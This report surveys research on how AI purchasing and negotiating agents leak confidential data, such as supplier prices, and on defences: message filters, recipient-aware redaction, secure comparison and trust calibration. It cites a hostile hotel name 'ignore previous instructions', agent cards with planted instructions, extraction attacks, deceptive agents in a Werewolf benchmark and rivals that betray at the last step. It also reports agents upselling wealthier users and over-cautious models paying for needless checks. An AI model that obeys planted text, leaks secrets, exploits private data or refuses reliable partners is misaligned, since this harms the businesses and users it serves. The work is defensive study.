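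The furniture maker could similarly replace €4.20 with "between €4 and €5". It should fix these bands in advance. If the software instead set each band at ten cents either side of the price, anyone who knew this could work out the price by taking the midpoint.

A separate filter restricts incoming messages. A language model converts the outsider's text into a form with fixed fields, such as price per night and star rating. An ordinary program then checks every field and deletes anything the form doesn't allow. The program also replaces hotel names with labels such as "hotel_3", because a malicious hotel could call itself "ignore previous instructions". If a supplier wrote "We're nearly sold out, so tell me what you pay Brandt and I'll see what I can do", the purchasing agent might receive only the stock level, because the form has no field for questions about other suppliers.

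Abdelnabi and colleagues tested both filters on simulated travel, property and insurance tasks. In the travel tasks, with GPT-5, attempts to extract private information succeeded 88.5% of the time without filters. Reducing the detail in the user's data lowered the success rate to 29.3%, restricting incoming messages lowered it to 20.7%, and doing both lowered it to 7.8%. With both filters, the agent completed 95.6% of the required parts of its task, compared with 96.6% without them. Restricting incoming messages therefore worked at least as well as reducing the detail in the user's data, which fits the evidence that agents often reveal secrets simply because someone asks.

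The researchers also compared their two filters with their own adaptation of AirGapAgent. Attacks succeeded 67.3% of the time against the adaptation and 5.5% of the time against the filters. This gap exaggerates the benefit of reducing detail, because the adaptation had no filter for incoming messages. The 29.3% result is a fairer comparison, although it covers four user profiles instead of two. The adaptation also had to judge which data was relevant to a very broad task, planning a whole trip with restaurants, activities and insurance, so a lot of private data would have seemed relevant.

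Both systems did worst at protecting private facts that were useful for the task. Attackers obtained these facts 76.2% of the time from the adaptation and 23.8% from the two filters. A current supplier price is this kind of fact in a negotiation. Most of the remaining leaks contained the right kind of information in too much detail, such as an exact amount in euros instead of a range. Others came from permitted fields that held free text. A "delivery terms" field would leak in the same way if it contained "free above €40,000, as agreed with Brandt".

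### Cleaning a message for its recipient

Within a company's own team, the right amount of detail depends on which agent will read the message. Ogundoyin and Ikram, who found that a team's arrangement affects who receives a secret, also built a filter called RECONS that takes the recipient into account. Suppose the furniture maker's coordinator writes "hinges now €4.20 from Brandt" to the agent that writes product descriptions. RECONS would process the message in three steps:

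1. **Detect.** Pattern matching looks for items such as amounts and account numbers, a specialised model looks for names, and a language model looks for secrets expressed in ordinary prose. Together they should flag both "€4.20" and "Brandt".
2. **Decide.** The software identifies the recipient and checks which values it may receive. It would let the message through unchanged to the finance agent, but the writer may see neither value.
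3. **Transform.** The software encrypts identifiers in a way that preserves their format, gives names consistent pseudonyms and rewrites sensitive prose. It deletes whatever it can't safely transform. The writer might receive "hinges now cost more".

Prices are awkward to transform. The encryption method needs a minimum number of possible values. Three-digit credit scores were too short for it, and a price of €4.20 also has only three digits. RECONS can add random noise to a number instead, but Ogundoyin and Ikram tested this only on synthetic values. Noise also protects less if the software draws a new random number for each message, because someone with enough messages can average the noisy prices to approximate the real one.

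In 405 test scenarios, unauthorised recipients could read 96.7% of the protected values when nothing filtered the messages, and 29.25% with RECONS. Deleting every detected value, whoever the recipient was, reduced this slightly further, to 28.3%. But RECONS preserved 94.1% of the disclosures that the rules allowed, compared with 20.5% under blanket deletion.

The evidence for that advantage is limited, because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained anything the rules allowed agents to share. A simpler version, which used a list of shareable fields and ignored the recipient, allowed every permitted disclosure and left 29.8% of the protected values exposed. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the list, and checking the recipient reduced exposure by only about half a percentage point. The check should matter more in a company where many agents are allowed to see a price and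 many others are not.

Ogundoyin and Ikram scored how much of a message's meaning survived, as a rough substitute for measuring whether the agents still completed their tasks. RECONS got 83.5% and blanket deletion got 99.3%. A message can't keep nearly all its meaning after losing its key facts, so a message probably scores well if it still reads smoothly. The researchers don't treat the higher score as evidence that blanket deletion is more useful.

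Better detection would help more than better transformation, since 95.5% of the remaining exposures were values that RECONS did not detect. It missed contextual secrets most often, and 55.7% of them stayed exposed. For example, a note that the furniture maker wants to leave Brandt by spring has no number or name format to search for.

An authorised recipient may also pass the price on. The researchers tried cleaning every value whose recipient had some route to an unauthorised agent, but dropped this step because it blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures in a preliminary test.

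### Finding a price with seven questions

Replacing a price with a yes-or-no answer seems safer than sending a vague version of it, but the answers add up. Suppose a supplier knows that a vending-machine owner pays between $0.50 and $1.50 for a drink, and may ask whether the price is below any amount it chooses. If the real price is $0.83, the supplier can find it like this:

| Is the price below... | Answer | Prices still possible |
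|---|---|---|
| $1.00? | Yes | $0.50 to $0.99 |
| $0.75? | No | $0.75 to $0.99 |
| $0.88? | Yes | $0.75 to $0.87 |
| $0.82? | No | $0.82 to $0.87 |
| $0.85? | Yes | $0.82 to $0.84 |
| $0.84? | Yes | $0.82 to $0.83 |
| $0.83? | No | $0.83 |

Each question splits the remaining prices roughly in half. Seven questions are enough to identify any whole-cent price from $0.50 to $1.50, because there are 101 such prices and seven answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. A range ten times as wide would take three more questions.

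The owner could allow three questions in total, which would leave up to 13 possible prices. The limit has to apply to all suppliers combined, because two suppliers can share their answers and one supplier can ask under several names. The owner could also respond only to binding offers. Each question would then be risky, because a supplier that tests $1.00 by offering to sell at that price may have to do so.

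Rejecting an offer gives the other side information about the rejecting agent's price limit. The agents in *From Chats to Markets* (2026) estimate the other side's limit before sending each message.

An agent's behaviour can reveal its price limit even if it never states a number. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), agents played shoppers who were willing to pay different amounts, and another agent estimated those amounts from the transcripts. After the researchers removed the descriptions of who the shoppers were, the estimates still rose by 93 cents for every extra dollar a shopper was willing to pay. This figure comes from group averages, so estimates from single conversations may be much less accurate. But the shoppers' questions and reactions to prices still revealed a lot about what they would pay, and a filter that deletes names and numbers would remove neither.

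### Facts that reveal a secret together

A supplier can also work out a price by combining answers that several agents consider harmless. For example, the furniture maker's warehouse agent might tell it how many hinges arrived, and the finance agent might tell it the invoice total.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested 119 scenarios in which an agent had to combine facts from several other agents. In one, separate agents held customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Together, their answers showed that John, who had no diagnosed heart condition, was buying equipment to check his heart. In other scenarios the combined facts were harmless and a colleague might legitimately need them, so a defence that refused every request would score badly.

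The researchers compared two defences with a baseline in which agents reasoned only about their own data. In the first, each agent also predicted what the asker already knew and what it could work out from the answer. In the second, the agents shared a record of earlier questions and answers, and any one of them could block a reply by voting against it. The table shows the share of harmful combinations each approach blocked, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded.

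| Defending model | Ordinary reasoning | Predicting the asker's knowledge | Shared record and vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Voting blocked slightly fewer harmful combinations than predicting what the asker knows, but it let more legitimate work through. However, the shared record gathers the agents' answers in one place, so if the furniture maker used this defence, any agent that could read the record could divide the invoice total by the number of hinges to get the supplier's price per hinge.

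A simpler defence may be enough for some models. When Patil and colleagues gave each agent a list of sensitive combinations and the earlier questions, GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of harmful requests with no loss of harmless ones. Qwen3-32B blocked only 29.8%, no better than with ordinary reasoning.

These tests are close to a worst case, because the attacker started with a correct plan for which facts to collect and Patil and colleagues designed the scenarios so that those facts could be combined. That may be why they found such leaks and Ogundoyin and Ikram, who studied ordinary teamwork, did not. Order quantities and invoice totals can also be combined, so before the furniture maker lets an agent reveal an invoice total, it should check what the other agents may say about the same order.

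### Removing the wrong facts

Withholding a fact from an agent may not help if the agent can infer it from something else. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested 13 models on recommending flights, health insurance and graduate programmes to fictional users. The users made identical requests, but 8 of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users.

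Blocking non-financial data didn't reliably reduce this gap. When the researchers hid users' employment from GPT-5.5, the difference between the insurance plans it recommended to richer and poorer users grew from $122 to $171 a month. Blocking financial data worked much better, reducing the gaps in recommended flight prices from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17.

However, the experiment's design made blocking financial data look more effective than it would be in practice. It used every combination of five attributes, including wealth and employment, exactly once, so half of the wealthy users had low-level jobs, as did half of the poor ones. Without the financial data, nothing in the profiles could distinguish the two groups, and the gap between them had to be close to zero. Real people's jobs, addresses and purchases reveal a lot about their wealth, even when their financial data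 are blocked.

Tests with emails give better evidence about inference. Much of the gap remained when agents had no profile and could only read the user's inbox. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $91 more for wealthy users when it could read the whole inbox, but $175 more when it could open only two emails. In 97% of the two-email trials, it opened both financial emails. A purchasing agent allowed to open any two documents might likewise choose Brandt's contract and price list. Limiting the number of documents therefore does little unless the company also chooses which documents the agent can open.

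The experiment studied how agents use private information, and the agents didn't pass it to anyone else. Science X's *Some AI agents use personal information to upsell wealthier individuals* notes that the experiment used invented users and mock products and didn't measure harm. But the same behaviour would be costly in purchasing. An agent that infers from the company's accounts that the company can afford €5 a hinge may accept a higher price, and the supplier would learn that it can ask for more next time.

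### Comparing limits in secret

A buyer's reservation price is the most it will pay, and a seller's is the least it will accept. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines the zone of possible agreement as the range between the two, which exists only if the buyer's reservation price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose the furniture maker will pay up to €4.50 a hinge and a supplier will accept €4.30 or more. They can agree on any price from €4.30 to €4.50. If the furniture maker's limit were €4.20, no deal would be possible, and negotiating would only risk leaking information from both sides.

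Secure two-party computation lets them find out which case applies without telling each other their limits. One common method is the garbled circuit, which works as follows:

1. The buyer's program writes the question "Is the buyer's limit at least as high as the seller's?" as a network of simple logical steps on zeros and ones.
2. It replaces every zero and one with a random code and encrypts each step, so that anyone holding one set of input codes can decrypt only the matching result.
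3. It sends the encrypted network to the seller's program, with the codes that represent €4.50. These codes look random, so the seller can't read the buyer's limit from them.
4. The seller's program obtains the codes for €4.30 through a cryptographic exchange that hides its choice from the buyer.
5. The seller's program runs the network, gets a yes or a no, and tells the buyer.

If both companies follow the procedure, each learns only the result and whatever it can infer from the result and its own limit. Versions that need more computation also protect against a company that breaks the rules, but no version can check that a company entered its real limit.

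The result itself reveals something about each company's limit. After a yes, the seller knows that the buyer will pay at least €4.30, and the buyer knows that the seller's minimum is €4.50 or less. If the seller can repeat the comparison with different limits, it can use the yes-or-no results to find the buyer's limit, just as the supplier found the price of the drink. The two companies should therefore agree on how many comparisons to run, or commit to their limits in advance.

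A more informative result could reveal the seller's exact limit. If the software returned the price halfway between the two limits, €4.40, the buyer could double it and subtract its own limit of €4.50 to get the seller's, €4.30.

*Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes agents that run such a comparison before they negotiate. It reports a delay of 120 milliseconds on high-end devices, which is negligible in a purchase, and an 8% rise in the success rate. That rise may not mean more deals, because skipping hopeless negotiations raises the success rate by itself.

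Comparing a single price is also much simpler than comparing whole contracts. To include delivery, quality and payment terms, a company would first have to put a number on what each term is worth to it.

### When sending less costs the deal

Withholding information is most likely to worsen a deal when the information would help the supplier make a better offer. Brandt charges €4.20 a hinge, or €3.90 above 50,000 units. Suppose the furniture maker needs 60,000 hinges a year and orders 5,000 a month. A minimiser that sends only what this month's order requires would withhold the yearly total. If Brandt would have given the discount for a yearly commitment, leaving out the total costs the furniture maker 30 cents a hinge, or €18,000 a year.

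The furniture maker has much less reason to reveal its spending limit, because knowing it doesn't help a supplier produce hinges more cheaply. Whether to reveal the current price is harder to decide, because it can raise or lower a new supplier's bid.

Fixed forms don't necessarily change how agents bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents playing companies in a supply chain showed the same bargaining patterns when they could exchange only structured offers. However, both sides already knew the retail price and the production cost, so they had less to explain to each other than most buyers and suppliers do. Travel bookings, where the two filters barely affected the agent's work, are also unusually easy to reduce to a form.

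A form works less well when the buyer doesn't know exactly what to ask for. A supplier that learns the hinges are for a light wardrobe door might suggest a cheaper model. This only works if the outgoing form has a field for the hinges' purpose and the incoming form has one for alternatives. AirGapAgent's rule of asking the user before sharing more information would help. The agent could ask a human buyer for permission to say what the hinges are for, while still keeping the spending limit out of its messages.

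## Trust calibration: deciding whom to tell

Forms and filters limit how much a message reveals, but an agent still has to decide whether a particular recipient should get the supplier's price at all. Trust calibration means deciding what to disclose based on the evidence that the recipient is who it claims to be and shares the principal's interests. An ally is a recipient that shares those interests, and a rival is one that would use the information against the principal.

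Let *p* be the probability that the recipient is an ally, *B* the benefit of telling an ally and *L* the loss from telling a rival. If refusing costs and gains nothing, the agent should disclose only if

p × B > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (B + L).

Suppose a vending-machine agent has found a cheap soda supplier. Telling a teammate would bring in $200, and telling a rival would cost $2,000. The agent should therefore share the supplier only if it is more than 2,000/2,200, or about 91%, confident that the other agent is a teammate. At 90% it should still refuse, because the expected gain is $180 and the expected loss is $200.

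The threshold depends on what the agent would reveal, so the same recipient may deserve one fact and not another. With invented figures, the furniture maker's thresholds for a new contact might look like this:

| Fact | Gain if ally | Loss if rival | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | €200 | €50 | 20% |
| Yearly order volume | €200 | €600 | 75% |
| Price paid to Brandt | €200 | €2,000 | 91% |

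The agent's confidence also has to be accurate. Of the recipients it rates 95% likely to be allies, about 95 in 100 should be allies. The vending agent would then gain an average of $90 per disclosure. If only 80 in 100 are allies, it loses an average of $240 per disclosure while expecting to gain $90.

### Three strangers, one teammate

In the Arena's team round, each agent had one teammate among three strangers. Before anyone wrote a message, each stranger had a one-third chance of being the teammate, and telling that stranger about the soda supplier would have lost an average of $1,267.

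Suppose a stranger writes, "I am your teammate." Of every 300 strangers, 100 are teammates, who all make this claim, and 200 are rivals, half of whom also make it. The claim raises the probability that the stranger is a teammate from one third to only one half, so disclosure still loses $900 on average. If all 200 rivals make the claim, the probability stays at one third. The probability passes the 91% threshold only if fewer than 10 rivals make the claim.

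The agent can do better by questioning all three strangers before it answers any of them. The teammate always claims to be the teammate, so if only one stranger makes that claim, it must be true. This happens a quarter of the time, when neither rival claims to be the teammate. If two strangers make the claim, each has a one-half chance of being the teammate, and if all three do, each has a one-third chance.

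Honest mistakes make this method unreliable, and some agents in the team round were wrong about which model they ran on. If one in five teammates mistakenly denies being a teammate, then when only one agent claims to be the teammate, that claim is true only two-thirds of the time.

Longer conversations may not help agents detect deception much either. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which players try to find the deceivers among them. The deceiving agents won 70% of games, whereas the two sides win about equally often when competent humans play.

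### What agents do when the prompt tells them to trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agent's trust affects what it reveals. In each of 1,488 conversations, one agent held sensitive information and another wanted something from the first. The 19 scenarios were set in companies, on a deep-sea expedition and in a Mars colony.

The researchers varied trust through the prompt. In the low setting, they told the agent holding the secret that it didn't trust the other character at all, and in the high setting, that it trusted the character very much. They seem to have left this sentence out in a middle setting.

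They then measured the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the agent's final answer went beyond the minimum the task required. A project manager preparing a budget, for example, needs the team's total payroll but not each person's salary. With the main framework, the rates were:

| Model | Low trust | Middle setting | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
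| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

For three of the four models, the middle rate was closer to the high-trust rate than to the low-trust one. If the middle prompt contained nothing about trust, those models treated an unknown agent more like a trusted one than a distrusted one.

In one scenario, which resembles a sales negotiation, the manager of a nearly bankrupt gold company has dinner with a client the company wants to keep, and the client asks whether the company can still pay its staff. High trust raised over-exposure from 25% to 55% for Qwen and to 44% for DeepSeek, while GPT revealed nothing at any setting.

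The disclosure rule requires agents to tell trusted recipients more, so doing so is a fault only when they disclose more than the recipient needs. A trusted project manager, for example, still needs only the total. The measure doesn't cleanly separate required disclosure from excess. Its strict version treats any disclosure as excess, so even giving an employee the warehouse password to rescue gold from a fire would count as excessive.

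Xu and colleagues also say that higher trust made agents more successful at their tasks. But the success rates they quote for Llama are identical to its over-exposure rates, and they cite the over-exposure graph as evidence. In many of the scenarios the task was to obtain the secret, so a success and a leak may be the same event. The study therefore gives good evidence that trust increases disclosure, but almost none about what the principal gains from trust.

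Telling an agent to distrust a recipient didn't reliably prevent leaks. At low trust, DeepSeek's leak rate was 12% in the main framework but 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen.

Xu and colleagues tested two defences on DeepSeek and Llama. The first split a secret among several agents, released it in stages and had the agents check one another. At high trust, it lowered the share of conversations in which agents revealed too much from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek and from 71% to 38% for Llama. At low trust, the rates rose by 9 and 10 points, which the researchers attribute to extra messages that their measure counted as exposure. The second defence, a guardian agent that checked each reply before it was sent, lowered the high-trust rates to 40% and 36%. The researchers recommend combining the defences but tested them only separately.

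Splitting could suit supplier pricing. The furniture maker could let one agent know that hinges cost €4.20 and another that they come from Brandt.

These models are old, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have repeated the experiment with newer ones. *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, a follow-up by Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), builds on the result with theory and a numerical simulation but includes no new tests of language models.

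### What a signature proves

An agent can ask for proof of identity instead of relying on what another agent says about itself. In the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, a company publishes an agent card at a standard address on its website. The card is a small file that gives the agent's name, skills and contact details. Another company's agent reads the card and decides whether to get in touch.

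The publisher can sign the card with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the protocol offers this assurance only where agents choose to sign. Requiring callers to authenticate themselves is also optional.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) explain in *We Have All the Cards* that a correctly signed card may still exaggerate the agent's skills or contain instructions aimed at the model that reads it. They found only 310 public cards in a search of 36.1 million internet domains, so for now a purchasing agent will rarely have one to check.

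They also built a system that uses a language model to spot manipulated cards. The best model caught 97.0% of the manipulations they had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. On a second set, made up of invented cards, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%, so protection depends heavily on which model does the checking.

Verifiable credentials can prove more than a signed card can. A credential is a statement about its holder, signed by a third party, that anyone can check without contacting the signer. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a central registry that would sign a credential for each agent. The credential would link the agent's identifier (based on its developer, its code and where it runs), its public key and the maximum permissions it may ever be given.

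Payment companies are further along. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate ties the user's authorisation to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants authenticate agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard launched a similar service in Australia in January 2026. These systems help a seller establish that an agent may spend someone's money, but not whether the seller should trust it with confidential information.

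### A competitor with genuine papers

Suppose an agent working for a competitor of the furniture maker presents a signed card and a valid credential from a registry. Both correctly identify the agent, but it will still use Brandt's price against the furniture maker. Rivals can obtain these documents as easily as allies can, so having them doesn't make an agent any more likely to share the furniture maker's interests.

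Credentials give the furniture maker a reliable name to look up in its own records, which can show whether that company is a customer, a supplier or a competitor. In the team round, a credential from Andon Labs naming each agent's team would have been enough, because the team determined whose side an agent was on. It is seldom so clear whose side a company is on. Brandt's credential would be equally valid if Brandt also made cabinets and competed with the furniture maker, and would probably remain valid if a competitor bought Brandt next month.

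*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the Agent2Agent protocol also doesn't cover the legal relationship between the agents' owners, so a request doesn't show whether the two companies have a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement can reduce the loss from a leak, even if it reveals little about the recipient's interests. If it halved the vending agent's loss to $1,000, the confidence needed to share would fall from 91% to 83%.

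A credential could give more direct evidence of a company's interests. Reid and colleagues describe claims that an agent can prove without revealing the details behind them. For example, an agent could prove that it has enough funds without showing its balance. Similarly, a trade association could certify that a company doesn't make furniture. Somebody would have to keep that certificate up to date, and a company that makes no furniture might still advise one that does.

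### Starting with small secrets

With staged disclosure, an agent first reveals something that would do little harm and watches how the recipient behaves. Suppose the vending agent starts out 50% sure that a stranger is an ally, and that allies always behave well while rivals do so half the time. Each stage the stranger passes doubles the odds that it is an ally. The agent is 89% sure after three stages, which isn't enough to reveal the soda supplier, and 94% sure after four.

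A patient rival defeats this by passing every stage. Reid and colleagues call this last-mile betrayal, in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. The furniture maker may also never see the result of its test, because a competitor that learns its order volume can use that information quietly.

Nipu and colleagues propose a trust score that falls faster than it rises. If an agent passes a share *r* of its checks, and each failure counts *w* times as much as a success, the score settles at r / (r + w(1 − r)). When failures count triple, an agent that passes 90% of its checks scores 0.75, and one that passes 30% scores about 0.13. When failures count ten times as much, the score exceeds one half only if *r* is above about 91%. This is the same as the vending agent's threshold, because its loss is also ten times its benefit.

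The system keeps separate scores for qualities such as factual reliability and conduct, and limits an agent's permissions mainly by its weakest score. In the simulation, it withdrew an adversary's permissions within a few interactions after the adversary's factual reliability collapsed, even if the adversary remained agreeable. But a competitor that collects prices can answer every factual question correctly, so its factual reliability score may not expose it. Withdrawing its access protects only the prices it has not yet seen.

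Agents also differ in whether they use small steps to learn how reliable a partner is. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested seven models on when to rely on a partner's work, when to check it and when to help. In 15 scenarios, the best first move was slightly worse in the short term but would reveal how reliable the partner was. GPT-5.6 Sol chose it every time, Claude Sonnet 5 once and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. The models had no supplier prices to protect from their partners, so the test is only indirect evidence about secrecy.

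Reputation systems let an agent draw on other companies' experience as well as its own. Reid and colleagues point out that these systems depend on lasting identities, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. An early example is MIT's Project NANDA, which is assembling a registry with signals such as accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. The agents themselves supply the reports, so they can collude to inflate or ruin a score.

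Even when ratings are honest, a reputation score may reflect how well an agent does its work rather than whether it keeps secrets. A rival can deliver accurate work on time for years, and a company whose price has leaked often can't tell who passed it on, so the leak may not lower the rival's score. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether reputation scores predict which agents keep secrets.

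### Asking a person about first contacts

A purchasing manager can look up an unfamiliar company, find out what it sells and phone its office. Whether this is worth the manager's time depends on how unsure the vending agent is. Assume the manager always reaches the right answer. If the agent is 50% sure, it would refuse without the check, so the check is worth half of $200, or $100. If the agent is 99% sure, it would disclose without the check, so the check saves 1% of $2,000, or $20. The check is worth most at the threshold, about $182. If the check costs $30, it is worth doing whenever the agent's confidence is between 15% and 98.5%.

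Reid and colleagues recommend human approval before irreversible or high-value actions, and accept that this makes the system slower and harder to scale. Requiring approval only for first contacts keeps the number of approvals low, because an agent that writes 300 messages a day may meet only a few new companies. Each approval should cover a named company and one kind of information, and it should expire. Otherwise, a manager who lets the agent discuss delivery dates with a company has in effect also approved that company's request for prices two months later.

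Agents sometimes pay for checks that aren't worth the cost. In 32 of Chu and Huang's scenarios, paying for a check was a mistake, but Gemini 3.8 Flash paid in 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 5 in 29. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a check that cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, making the best choice at every stage in 314 of all 324 scenarios. But the scenarios stated the costs and the rules of the partner's behaviour, which a purchasing agent would have to estimate.

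Giving a model the exact probabilities didn't reliably help. On a smaller set of decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones. The furniture maker would therefore do better to have ordinary software compare the agent's confidence with the threshold and call the manager when a check is worthwhile.

That software needs testing too. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) examined agents that follow add-on instructions from outside sources and found that 31 of the 89 weaknesses that approval settings should have covered were still exploitable.

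### The cost of turning allies away

Refusing everyone can be expensive. If 95 of the vending agent's next 100 contacts are allies, telling all of them would bring in $19,000 and lose $10,000, so refusing them all gives up $9,000. Checking every contact at $30 each and telling only the allies would leave $16,000. If only 80 are allies, telling everyone would lose a net $24,000. Refusing everyone is then better than telling everyone, but checking would still earn $13,000.

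Even an accurate filter can reject more allies than rivals when rivals are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agent cards are manipulated. At the best rates that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report, a filter would catch 97 of them and wrongly flag 168 of the 9,900 honest ones. A company should have someone review the flagged cards, because rejecting them all automatically would lose those 168 honest contacts.

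Models can also be too cautious with partners that have already proved reliable. In one of Chu and Huang's scenarios, keeping the ordinary contract was the cheapest choice after a partner had succeeded, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a more protective one.

A refusal can be temporary. The furniture maker's agent can give a new contact the delivery date now and say that a colleague will reply about prices tomorrow. If the contact is an ally, the one-day delay usually does little harm.

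Refusing a real ally does more harm when the request is urgent, and agents are also less careful with urgent requests. Xu and colleagues found an over-exposure rate of 41% when requests were unexpected or urgent, compared with 20% when someone impersonated another person. The furniture maker could name a manager to handle urgent requests the same day, so that its agent doesn't have to choose between losing an ally and telling a stranger what Brandt charges.
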